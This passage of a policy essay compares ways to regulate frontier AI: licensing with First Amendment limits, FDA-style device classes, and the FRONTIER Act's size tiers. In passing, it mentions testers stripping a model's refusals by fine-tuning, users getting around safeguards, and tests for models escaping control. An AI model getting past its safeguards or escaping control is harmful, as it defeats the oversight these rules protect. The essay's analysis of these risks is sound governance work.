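Salvador suggests that developers could gather more data in secure test environments. Officials could require them to reduce risks "as low as reasonably practicable" where nobody can measure the risk precisely, and could start with broad principles before writing detailed rules. Salvador still lists writing the requirements and proving compliance among the problems on which researchers must make real progress before approval can work. Much of that work remained in 2026. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the justification of deployment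 decisions as an unsolved problem, although some rules now require companies to explain in a report why they chose to deploy.

Smith also thought in 2024 that the science of testing was in its infancy, but concluded that this made rigorous testing more important. The licence could depend at first on whether the developer had carried out proper tests, and later on the results as well. That seems a reasonable way to begin, but until the results count, an official could not refuse a licence to a developer that ran all the tests and got worrying results.

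Even when each test is good, a safe model can fail a licence review that has many of them. If there are 50 tests, the model has a 99 per cent chance of passing each one, and the errors are independent, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of passing them all. The Board therefore has to allow some retests. But if a dangerous model fails a test 95 per cent of the time and its developer gets five attempts, the model has about a 23 per cent chance of passing at least once. The rules need to limit attempts, and officials should see the failures as well as the pass.

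### A product that keeps changing

An aircraft design mostly stays the same after the FAA approves it, but developers keep adjusting their models. Outsiders also build better software around a model, which can make it more capable without changing the model itself. Six months after the Board approves a model, people may be using something rather different.

Salvador would let a developer retrain a released model to fix a newly discovered danger, as long as it tells the agency. The developer could keep selling the model while it or the agency repeats some of the tests. This is sensible, because delaying safety repairs would leave users exposed for longer. But it also gives developers a reason to get a modest version approved and add the ambitious parts later as "repairs". Officials would need a way to tell real repairs from upgrades, such as a limit on how much a model's test scores can rise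 before the developer must apply again.

The number of models could grow too. Salvador thinks an agency could cope because few companies can afford to train above 10^26 operations. But he also cites a projection that the cost of matching the abilities expected at that threshold will fall from over $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. If that is roughly right, the agency must either leave dangerous models below the threshold unreviewed or lower the threshold and review far more applications. An AI agency with a few dozen staff could fall behind quickly. By comparison, the FAA has more than 1,400 people working on aircraft certification.

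Salvador seems too optimistic that subsidies and extra help from officials can easily fix the burden on small and entering firms. Salvador's own report notes that companies with more products tend to get approval faster and with less evidence, because the regulator already knows them. Tern would still lack a record of past approvals even if a subsidy paid for its tests.

### Prior restraint

In the United States, a licensing law might also violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government measures that block speech in advance. Requiring a licence to publish is a standard example. Courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech.

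In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required an arms-export licence for his encryption program. A federal district court agreed with him that software could be speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which people read, from object code, which only gives a machine instructions. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, note that the case does not bind other courts. They think model weights are more like object code, because people don't read them to learn what the developer thinks. They expect courts to protect training algorithms, at least to some extent, and the text that people use models to write.

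Mark and Scher still advise legislators to assume that the First Amendment applies. A court would then ask whether the licence targets what a model says. If it doesn't, the government needs to show only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. They expect most safety rules to survive this test. A requirement that a model refuse to explain how to make a biological weapon is harder to defend. Because it concerns particular content, the government would have to show a compelling interest and a narrowly written rule.

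That is difficult but not hopeless. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a group from giving legal and other training to designated terrorist organizations, without requiring proof that an attack was coming soon. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could cover a model that helps people make biological weapons, though judges might find the risk of losing control over an AI system too speculative.

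Careful procedure can make a licence on speech acceptable. According to Mark and Scher, the law must set clear standards, require a prompt decision, let the applicant go to court and make the government justify a refusal. They believe an approval process can include enough of these protections. A rule that regulates only the time, place and manner of speech may not need all of them.

The last requirement fits badly with Salvador's plan, in which Tern must prove that its model is safe. The leading case, *Freedman v. Maryland*, is a 1965 decision about film censorship that required the censor either to license a film within a short, fixed time or to go to court to stop it. An AI law that followed this rule would work much like merger control, with a waiting period and then a lawsuit. The regulator could no longer keep a model off the market simply by not responding, and that power was the main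 reason to choose a licence. The requirement for clear standards is also hard to meet while nobody has agreed on the tests.

A legislature that wants to keep the burden on developers is therefore relying on courts to treat weights as unprotected, or the licence as a rule about something other than speech. It could write a fallback into the statute so that, if a court struck down the licence, the same filing would start a 60-day wait during which the agency could seek an injunction. Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a new law giving an agency the power to license models, because courts are unlikely to find such a large power in an old one.

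### Industries that changed tier

American drug law later moved from the 60-day clock to full approval. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the FDA 180 days to review new drugs and required companies to prove that they worked. Companies could no longer start selling if the FDA failed to respond in time, and a deadline helps applicants much less when nothing happens after the agency misses it. According to figures that Salvador cites, the median review in 1980 took 32.5 months, more than five times the 180 days.

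By 2022 the median had fallen to 11 months. Salvador attributes the drop to the experience that regulators and companies had gained. The fees that Congress let the FDA charge from 1992 probably explain much of it too, since they paid for more reviewers and came with target dates. The 1962 law also demanded more evidence, so it is hard to say how much of the earlier delay came from the new default.

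The rules for new industrial chemicals changed in a similar way in 2016. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days before making a new chemical. If the agency did nothing, the company could begin. The 2016 amendments require the EPA to make a finding on every new chemical before anyone can manufacture it. If it lacks the information to judge the risk, it must restrict the chemical, usually by an order, until it knows more. The 90-day limit still applies, but if the EPA misses it, the company gets its fee back and must still wait for a finding before starting production.

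Congress made other changes that could have slowed reviews or discouraged companies from applying. It told the EPA to ignore costs when judging risk and to consider workers and other people with higher exposure. It also set deadlines for reviewing older chemicals, which required some of the same experts. Comparing filings or review times before and after 2016 would mix these effects. The new requirement also applied immediately, even to pending notices. Lawmakers could avoid that problem in AI licensing by having the regulator hire examiners first and letting pending applications finish under the old rules.

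European telecoms regulation, by contrast, moved away from case-by-case licensing. Under a 1997 directive, EU countries could require individual licences for many telecoms services. A 2002 directive, which took effect the following year, replaced most of these with a general authorization. A country may still ask a new company to notify the regulator, but it cannot make the company wait for a decision before starting business.

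This ought to have made entry easier, but the effect is hard to separate from other changes at the time. The EU had opened the market to full competition in 1998 and then made the former monopolies share their local lines with rivals. Telecoms investment also collapsed after 2000. A count of new companies before and after the directive would reflect all of these changes.

The EU reform dropped the licence for entering the business but kept some individual permissions, particularly for radio frequencies, where a newcomer could directly harm other companies by disrupting their signals. An AI law could likewise require licences only for publishing weights.

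## Sorting models into classes, as medical devices are sorted

A law that required approval only for publishing weights would divide models into two groups and treat one more strictly. American law has sorted medical devices in a similar way since 1976, using three classes that determine a manufacturer's duties.

### How the FDA classifies a device

The FDA assigns a class to each type of device, so a manufacturer can usually look up its class before designing anything. Daily-wear soft contact lenses and extended-wear lenses, which people can sleep in, are separate types. The class depends on the intended use and on how much control the FDA thinks is needed to keep that type reasonably safe and effective.

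Class I is for low-risk devices such as ventilator tubing. The manufacturer registers its factory, lists the device, follows basic quality rules and reports serious injuries. It can usually start selling without a review.

Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one legally on sale, which may date from before 1976. The new device must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make it less safe or effective. The filing is officially called "premarket notification", but it is in effect a light form of licensing, because the company must wait for an answer and the FDA can reject even a complete filing.

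Class III devices pose the highest risk and generally need premarket approval. The manufacturer must prove that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

A new kind of device with nothing to compare it to goes into class III automatically. Since 1997, its manufacturer has been able to request a lower class through a route called De Novo. If the request succeeds, competitors can use the device as the comparison for their own 510(k) filings, so they benefit from the first company's work. Small companies are less often first into a new device market.

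The fees below apply from October 2026 to September 2027, according to the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*. The last column gives the agency's targets, which exclude the days it spends waiting for a company's answers.

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Review target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt (most of class I, some of class II) | None | None | No review |
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
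| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 180 days, or 320 with an outside panel |

Factories also pay $13,785 a year to register. A company and its affiliates must have had receipts below $100 million in the latest tax year to get the 75 per cent discount on applications, according to Lachman Consultants' *FY 2026 MDUFA Fees* (2025). A company with receipts below $30 million may pay nothing for its first premarket application.

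The fees are a small part of what the routes cost. Parker Rogers's *Regulating the Innovators* (2025) cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young device companies. The companies put the average cost of the 510(k) route at $24 million and the delay to their launch at ten months. They put the cost of premarket approval at $75 million. Companies have a reason to exaggerate such figures, but even if the true costs were a tenth as high, a discount on the fee would make little difference to a new entrant.

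### Moving a device down a class

The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class, which lets researchers study the effects of the stricter rules. Rogers collected the moves made from 1980 to 2015. His main results cover 12 types that the agency moved from class III to class II on its own initiative, and a larger group that it moved from class II to class I.

Rogers compared the change in each type after its move with the change over the same years in types that had not moved. He used three comparison groups: types with similar records before the move, types that treat similar ailments, and types that the FDA moved later. *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (ProMarket, 2023) gives contact lenses as an example. The number of new daily-wear lenses rose sharply after the FDA moved them to class II, while the number of new extended-wear lenses, which stayed in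 class III, held steady.

After device types moved from class III to class II, patents and new devices rose by between 140 and 337 per cent, depending on the measure and the comparison group. The number of companies making their first FDA submission rose by 600 per cent, but from a low base, going from one company per device type every ten years to about seven. Submissions by the companies with the least FDA experience rose by about 850 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for the most experienced, so the stricter class III had apparently been holding back newcomers most.

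Moving devices from class II to class I had smaller effects. New-firm entry, measured by patents, rose by 72 per cent. Patents overall rose by 62 per cent, but that increase was not statistically significant against the comparison group Rogers prefers.

Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved from class III to class II, though his preferred comparison suggests more hospitalizations. Surprisingly, hospitalizations fell by 61 to 71 per cent after devices moved from class II to class I. He thinks this is because manufacturers could often defeat lawsuits by showing they had complied with class II rules, and had to worry more about being sued once those rules were gone. Two findings support this explanation. Safety improved most at large companies, which have more assets to lose, and it did not improve after a later round of deregulation in which manufacturers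 had no such defence to begin with.

The study covers established devices, and it cannot show what would happen if the FDA moved a device type at random, because the agency picks types that already look fairly safe for their class. The evidence on injuries is also weaker than the evidence on entry. Rogers could adjust the injury counts of only 15 of the types moved to class I for how often doctors used them, and of too few of the types moved to class II to be useful. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler described an earlier draft's injury results for moves to class II as mixed and somewhat noisy.

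The finding about newcomers probably applies to AI better than the finding about safety does. A lighter class would improve safety through lawsuits only if it made developers easier to sue, and Tern has few assets to lose. Rogers suggests requiring such companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer has a reason to check on them.

He also found that older types of device did better after a move. On his fitted line, the share of injury reports that were serious stayed the same for types that had been on the market for about 30 years if they moved to class II, and about 63 years if they moved to class I. Younger types tended to get worse. These ages are rough estimates from a small number of moves, but chatbots like Tern's, which have been on sale for about four years, are far younger than either age.

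### How much testing is worth requiring

Rogers's results support relaxing old rules on familiar products. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied new products in the highest class. They compared the American and European markets for coronary stents (small tubes that hold open a blocked artery) from 2004 to 2013. Both regions required evidence that a stent was safe, but the FDA also required proof that it worked, which usually meant a large trial.

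On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But manufacturers had published a trial for 20 per cent of the stents sold only in Europe, compared with 85 per cent of those the FDA approved, and the American trials were nearly five times as large.

To find out whether the extra trials were useful, Grennan and Town studied stent use in European hospitals while some of the stents were still in American trials. Use of those stents increased and became steadier over time, as expected if doctors were learning from the results. Stents that were not in American trials showed neither pattern. Doctors seemed to learn almost nothing from ordinary use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened next.

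The paper then used a model of the market to weigh this information against the cost and delay of getting it. The best policy required trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's, a length statistically indistinguishable from what the FDA already required. More testing in Europe could raise the total benefit to buyers and manufacturers by an estimated 3 to 7 per cent. If doctors could learn as much after approval as they do from trials, at no extra cost, the gain would be 15 to 18 per cent.

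A legislature can't use Grennan and Town's stent study to decide how many months to spend testing an AI model. Both regions in the study had the same safety standard, so it doesn't show how much safety testing is worthwhile, which is what frontier AI laws are mostly about. Its calculation also leaves out harm to third parties. In a post for the London School of Economics (LSE), Grennan and Town advise care in applying the results beyond stents.

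The finding about ordinary use is more helpful because it supports letting developers sell access through their own servers before they publish weights, as long as somebody records what users do with the model. But some dangers might not be discovered until they cause a disaster.

### How small differences accumulate

The 510(k) route has a weakness that an AI law could easily copy. Each new device has to resemble an earlier one, but that device may have reached the market by resembling an even earlier one, and so on back for decades. The FDA might never have required a clinical trial of any device in the chain.

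An implant might fail in 1 per cent of patients. A competitor's version that fails a tenth more often could be cleared by comparison with it, because the reviewer would not notice so small a difference. The next manufacturer could then compare its implant with that version. After ten such steps the failure rate would be 2.6 per cent, although every reviewer saw two nearly identical devices. A manufacturer can even compare its product with a device that another company has recalled, unless the FDA has formally removed that device from the market.

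Rogers notes that the Institute of Medicine, which advised the American government on health, concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route was not enough to assure safety. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached American patients by this route without a clinical trial of its own, and the company recalled it worldwide in 2010 after too many patients needed a second operation.

AI developers already make similar comparisons. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* describes choosing a "reference class" of existing models to anticipate a new model's risks. This is sensible inside a company, but in a law it could let abilities increase gradually with each new model. If Tern's model completes 14 per cent of a set of cyberattack tasks and each successor is allowed to complete 5 percentage points more than the last, the fifth successor could complete 39 per cent. Such changes could accumulate much faster in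 AI than they did in hip implants, because developers release new models several times a year.

The remedy is to compare each model with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor. Officials should also reopen a comparison if somebody breaks the older model's safeguards, since the newer model probably relies on similar ones.

### A draft for AI

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggests that AI systems could be sorted into risk tiers by the harm they are likely to cause, with required precautions for each tier. Nobody can calculate that harm reliably, so a statute would have to use test scores. The draft below applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For simplicity, it classifies them by a single score, the share of 200 cyberattack tasks that a model completes with its safeguards switched off. A real law would add tests for biological weapons and for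 escaping control, and would put each model in the strictest class that any of its scores required.

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Under 20% | 20% to 60%, with safeguards that meet the standard | Over 60%, or at least 20% without such safeguards |
| Duty | Report at release and after incidents | Give 30 days' notice and meet set standards | Get approval before release |
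| If officials do nothing | The developer may release at once | The developer may release after 30 days | The model stays off the market |

To meet the safeguard standard, a model must refuse or block at least 99 per cent of harmful requests during two weeks of attempts by paid outside testers.

Tern's model completes 14 per cent of the tasks, so it is in class I regardless of its safeguards. An incumbent's model completes 45 per cent, but it runs only on the company's servers and blocks 99.5 per cent of the testers' requests, so it goes into class II. A second challenger's model also completes 45 per cent, but the challenger plans to publish the weights. The testers remove the model's refusals in an afternoon with a little more training, so it needs approval even though it is no more capable than the incumbent's.

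Sorting models into classes burdens Tern less than a single rule for every model above the compute threshold would. A challenger that is still behind the leaders pays for testing and reports but does not have to wait before release. If Tern's next model completes 35 per cent, Tern will need proper safeguards and will have to give a month's notice, but by then it should have some revenue.

The 20 per cent line also needs a margin for error. A model that would complete 20 per cent of such tasks in the long run will usually score between 14 and 26 per cent on a set of 200, so chance could decide its class.

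Some work already exists on where to draw the lower line. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for developers whose models are less capable than the leading ones. A model counts as below the hazard threshold only if it scores below a set threshold on every listed test. METR leaves these thresholds blank but gives reference scores. On one test of laboratory protocols, for example, human experts scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 57.4 per cent. The upper line is harder to draw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists evaluation methods and measures of loss of control among things that do not yet exist, so a legislature could not simply copy a number into the statute.

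### Where the comparison with devices fails

A device company can plan around its class from the start, but Tern would learn its class only by testing the finished model, after spending at least $400 million. Officials could assign a provisional class from Tern's forecasts, but they would need a default for when the forecasts are unreliable. If they copied the FDA and put everything new in class III, most frontier models would start there, since each can do something its predecessors couldn't, and the scheme would become ordinary licensing with a De Novo route for exceptions. Starting every model in class I would protect challengers, but it would leave a surprisingly dangerous model almost unregulated until somebody tested it. A provisional class II seems the best compromise. The developer would have to secure the weights and the test environment during training, and the final tests would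 move the model up or down.

The FDA also relies on intended use, which lets it treat two kinds of contact lens differently. Tern's customers might use the same model to tutor children, write software and look for flaws in a bank's website. If the class depended on the use Tern declared, Tern could declare only tutoring to get a less strict class. The draft avoids this by testing what the model can do, but then a company that sells only tutoring has to meet standards meant to prevent cyberattacks. That is justified only if someone could realistically steal the model or prompt it to attack a bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid the problem by regulating the developer, but officials would still have to decide which of its models to examine first.

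Classes for AI would also go out of date quickly. The FDA took about a decade to reclassify daily-wear contact lenses after deciding internally to do so. A model could belong in a different class within a month if users found a way around its safeguards or connected it to better software. Retesting every six months would catch some of these changes, as would requiring an immediate new test after certain events, such as the publication of a method for removing the safeguards. Thresholds go out of date too. In 2023 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, was working on a definition of frontier AI that included a score of 70 per cent on a general-knowledge exam called MMLU. Thomas Larsen, its director, pointed out that Llama 2, then the best open model, scored 68.9 per cent. A critic replied that dozens of modified versions had already passed 70 and were nowhere near dangerous.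 Larsen answered that the threshold was meant to give officials legal authority over any model that might be dangerous, not to imply that every model above it was.

### The Center for AI Policy's four tiers

The group, which has since closed, later published a complete bill, announced in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The blogger Zvi went through the bill section by section in *RTFB*.

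A model trained with fewer than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the usual American threshold, would at first count as low concern and face no restrictions. A model above that line would be of medium concern. Its developer would have to register a training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80 per cent on any of the chosen benchmarks, the developer would have to stop training and report to the agency. The model would then be of high concern and need permits. The bill left a fourth tier, for extremely high concern, to be defined within a year.

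The monthly tests handle a product whose abilities emerge during development better than anything in device law does. But the bill has no equivalent of class II, so Tern can keep training until it reaches 80 per cent, when it must stop and apply for permission, with much of its $350 million already spent. It would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, the weights and the deployment, and new ones after substantial changes. Panels of three officials would have 60 days for each application, or 240 days in total if Tern had to apply for the permits one at a time, and the bill itself allows for the possibility that the agency will have too few staff to keep up.

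A fast track would relieve some developers of this by letting them fill in a form of less than two pages if their system was for a purpose such as self-driving cars, weather forecasting, fraud detection, search or image generation. This would cost a small company almost nothing, and it makes sense for a system that can do only one job. Zvi objected that eligibility should depend mainly on what the system can do. A reader he quotes, Jules Robins, gave the example of a model built to predict supply and demand, which might have to learn a great deal about the world to do it well. The fast track therefore has the same problem as sorting by intended use. It would be safer if applicants also had to pass the test for class I, which would add some cost but still spare them the permits.

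A year later, the Center for AI Policy (2025) replaced this bill with one that exempted narrow AI and any developer spending less than $1 billion on training, a threshold based on company size. Larger developers would need an independent audit before a new federal office could grant a deployment permit. Tern would be exempt even if its $500 million model completed all 200 attack tasks.

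## Exempting smaller developers

The Center for AI Policy's second bill would have exempted Tern completely, but the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would also create emergency orders, would not. Any developer that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations would have some duties under the Act, and more as its revenue and spending grow.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

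The lowest tier has no revenue or spending test, according to the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives. Tern would have to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. It would also have to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one had happened. S.B. 53's penalty clause does not apply to smaller developers, but this bill would fine them up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Tern could be fined up to $30 million for publishing a report 30 days late.

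Tern's report might contain little about danger. It must include any assessment of catastrophic risk that Tern made under a safety framework, but only larger developers have to write a framework.

The middle tier covers "large" developers, companies that together with their affiliates have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. They must publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an independent auditor every year. They must also register with the Commerce Department, pay a fee, and normally send a summary of their internal-use risks every three months. The registration form closely resembles New York's, but the penalty for not filing is $10,000 a day, ten times as much as in New York.

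A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It has all the duties above and must also hire an independent verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. The verifier judges whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, while the auditor only checks whether the company followed its framework. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much to the verifier's judgement.

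The verifier reports at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to explain how it will correct any faults, and the verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on the plan. The verifier can't block a release, but it can lose its licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Because the bill protects the verifier from almost all lawsuits, the threat of losing its licence has to be its main incentive to be strict.

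Tern's $500 million model leaves it in the lowest tier. If it spends another $600 million on a second model within three years, and its sales over that time pass $50 million, it enters the middle tier and has 90 days to comply. The Commerce Department would have to apply the test month by month, so Tern could drop back to the lowest tier once the first model's costs were more than 36 months old.

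The definition of development spending includes money spent on security and evaluation, so a company approaching $1 billion moves closer to the threshold when it hires people to protect its model weights. The effect is probably small, but Congress could easily remove it by excluding those costs.

### The November revision

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts released in June 2026. That draft set a single threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, which would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The two sponsors introduced the three-tier version on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee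 this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November, but not the full text. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats will control both chambers but President Trump can still veto it.

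Trahan also wants to change how the bill treats state laws. The July version would have barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that ban. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the November outline would keep state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does.

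This matters for the size thresholds because the federal and state tests cover different companies. Suppose a developer earned $600 million last year and has spent $700 million on AI over the last three years. California and New York would treat it as large, but it would fall in the lowest federal tier. The July bill would have freed it from the states' heavier duties without replacing them. The November version would apparently leave those state duties in place.

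Conversely, a company with $100 million in sales and $2 billion in spending over three years would be large under the federal bill but small under the state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the technology trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is plausible for a small app company selling in 50 states. For a company that can pay to train a model above 10^26 operations, reading a few sets of definitions is a minor expense, and the extra audits matter more.

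### Where other schemes draw the line

Two other American bills have used similar tests. Utah's HB 286 died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), though its sponsor plans to bring it back. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its two tests.

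*The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* (Anthropic, 2025) suggested example thresholds based only on company size. The EU AI Act has no revenue threshold for models in its systemic-risk class, though it calls for simpler ways for small firms to comply.

| Scheme | Who is covered | Line for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models above 10^26 operations | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion spending in 36 months, then over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
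| California S.B. 53 | Models above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act | Models above 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year |
| Utah HB 286 (failed) | Models above 10^26 operations | At least $500 million revenue a year |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Over $100 million of training compute, and at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year | None |
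| Anthropic's 2025 examples | About $100 million revenue, or about $1 billion of research or capital spending, a year | None |
| EU AI Act | Models from 10^25 operations | None, but simpler compliance for small firms |

Illinois's S.B. 315 is similar to the California and New York laws, and the June federal draft seems to be based partly on all three.

The FRONTIER Act's first revenue threshold is $50 million over 36 months, or about $17 million a year, which is a thirtieth of the Californian figure. A challenger with modest sales will therefore exceed it early, and the $1 billion spending test will usually determine when the challenger moves up.

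The Kill Switch Act's revenue test, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, has a serious flaw. A new model had no revenue in the previous year, so the shutdown power would not cover it in the months after release, when people know least about how it behaves.

In the EU, a small or medium-sized firm has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. Tern has no sales yet, so it could qualify if it kept its staff below 250 and no larger company owned a big share of it. The EU's approach would then make its paperwork easier, but Tern would stay in the systemic-risk class because its model is twelve times over the EU's compute threshold.

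### Fixed costs and the reason to stay small

The economists William Brock and David Evans set out the case for lighter duties for small firms in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985). Fixed compliance costs burden small firms, and the regulator also bears a fixed cost for each firm it supervises. If a small firm causes little harm, regulating it fully may cost society more than the harm does.

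One supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, argues that tying the duties to large investments lets smaller innovators build things instead of dealing with red tape.

The argument is convincing for many kinds of pollution but much less so for frontier AI. A factory with a tenth of the output usually emits about a tenth as much, but if someone uses Tern's model to attack a water system, the damage doesn't depend on Tern's revenue. A size exemption therefore needs separate evidence that small developers' models are less dangerous.

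A sharp threshold can also change how firms behave. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied a French example in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Firms cluster just below that size, and their number drops abruptly at 50. Using data from 1995 to 2007, the researchers estimated that the laws imposed a cost on firms equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. They put the total loss at 3.4 per cent of national output on their main assumptions, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Unemployment accounts for most of the difference, so the larger figure reflects French wages more than the effect of size thresholds in general.

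Later French research by Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues (2022) suggested that many firms in the cluster were under-reporting their staff. If so, the thresholds kept fewer firms small than the official counts implied. A regulator should expect some under-reporting from AI developers too, since a company can record an AI development cost as "general computing" more easily than it can leave an employee out of its headcount.

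Tern might face a cliff of this kind at $50 million in sales. Suppose it has already spent $1.1 billion, the middle tier would cost it $15 million over three years, and it keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales. It would need another $60 million in sales to cover the $15 million. If it expected sales to reach only $100 million, it would make more money by stopping at $50 million.

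Investors who have put more than $1 billion into Tern will want it to grow far beyond either figure. Tern is more likely to delay some sales for a few months, or give away access it could have charged for, than to stay small permanently. The top line should have even less effect, because a verifier that cost $30 million a year would add less than 1 per cent to spending of $10 billion over three years.

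### A lab with no revenue

A much larger problem is that the bill requires a company to meet both conditions before it moves up. A lab that spends $12 billion in 36 months and sells nothing passes both spending tests but fails both revenue tests, so it stays in the lowest tier with Tern. Safe Superintelligence, for example, announced when Ilya Sutskever co-founded it in 2024 that it would sell nothing until it had built its first product, a safe superintelligence.

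The lab would have hardly any duties in practice. A developer must publish the public report only when it makes a model available to others, so a lab that keeps its models to itself would never have to publish one. It would not register, so the Commerce Department might not know it exists. It would still have to report incidents, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but there would be no auditor or verifier inside the company to warn him.

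The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", which might narrow the gap a little. A lab that has raised $12 billion will keep much of it in the bank for a while. At 4 per cent, $4 billion earns $160 million a year, and if a court counted that interest as revenue, the lab would enter the middle tier. It would still be far below the $5 billion needed for the top tier. The gap also closes if a large company controls the lab, because the affiliates' revenue counts.

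Congress could fix this by changing "both" to "either", but that would bring in companies it probably doesn't want to cover. The figures below are for 36 months, and each company has trained one model above 10^26 operations.

| Company | Revenue | AI spending | Both tests (the bill) | Either test | Spending alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab with no sales | $0 | $12 billion | Lowest | Top | Top |
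| Tern, early in its sales | $60 million | $500 million | Lowest | Middle | Lowest |
| Retailer with one model | $30 billion | $400 million | Lowest | Top | Lowest |
| Incumbent | $40 billion | $50 billion | Top | Top | Top |

An either-or test would make the retailer hire a verifier because of its grocery revenue, and it would move Tern up before it had spent $1 billion. A test of spending alone sorts all four companies more sensibly. Revenue reasonably measures what a company can pay in fees, but a lab that can spend $12 billion on research can also pay for a verifier.

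A phase-in would instead reduce the sudden jump in duties at the threshold. The bill gives a newly large developer 90 days to meet every duty, including its first audit. Congress could require the framework after 90 days and allow a year for the audit, or start some duties at $500 million of spending and the rest at $1 billion. Smaller steps give a company less reason to stay below any one of them, though they also create more thresholds to dispute. A lab with no sales would still be exempt if each step kept a revenue test.

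### Whether small developers can build dangerous models

All of these fixes assume that money is a fair guide to danger. Published figures for DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, suggest that it can be a poor one. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold. Yet it competed with leading American systems of its day. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training at less than $6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments.

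Followers can spend less because the leaders have already paid to find out what works. For an exemption, how long followers take to catch up matters more than how much they spend. *Chinese AI Models Have Lagged the US Frontier by 7 Months on Average Since 2023* (Epoch AI, 2026) found gaps of between four and 14 months. Because leading Chinese models have nearly always had open weights and leading American ones have not, this is also a rough measure of the open-weight lag. A more direct comparison that Epoch published in October 2025 put the open-weight lag at about three months.

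Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. If an open-weight model matches that ability three to 14 months later, it would appear between July 2026 and June 2027. This estimate is rough because Epoch measured general ability, and skill at cyberattacks may spread faster or slower. Some open models also come from large companies, such as Alibaba.

Even so, a developer with much less money than the leaders can probably build a model that would have worried officials a year earlier. By then, defenders have had some time to fix the flaws that the first such model could find. An exemption is still safer for a developer that sells access through its own servers than for one that publishes its model's weights.

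The FRONTIER Act's compute, revenue and spending thresholds would work badly as technology improves, because the Under Secretary must review them every two years but may only raise them. If a dangerous model that costs $1 billion today costs $100 million in 2029, its developer will fall below the middle tier, and the Commerce Department will have no power to put it back in that tier.

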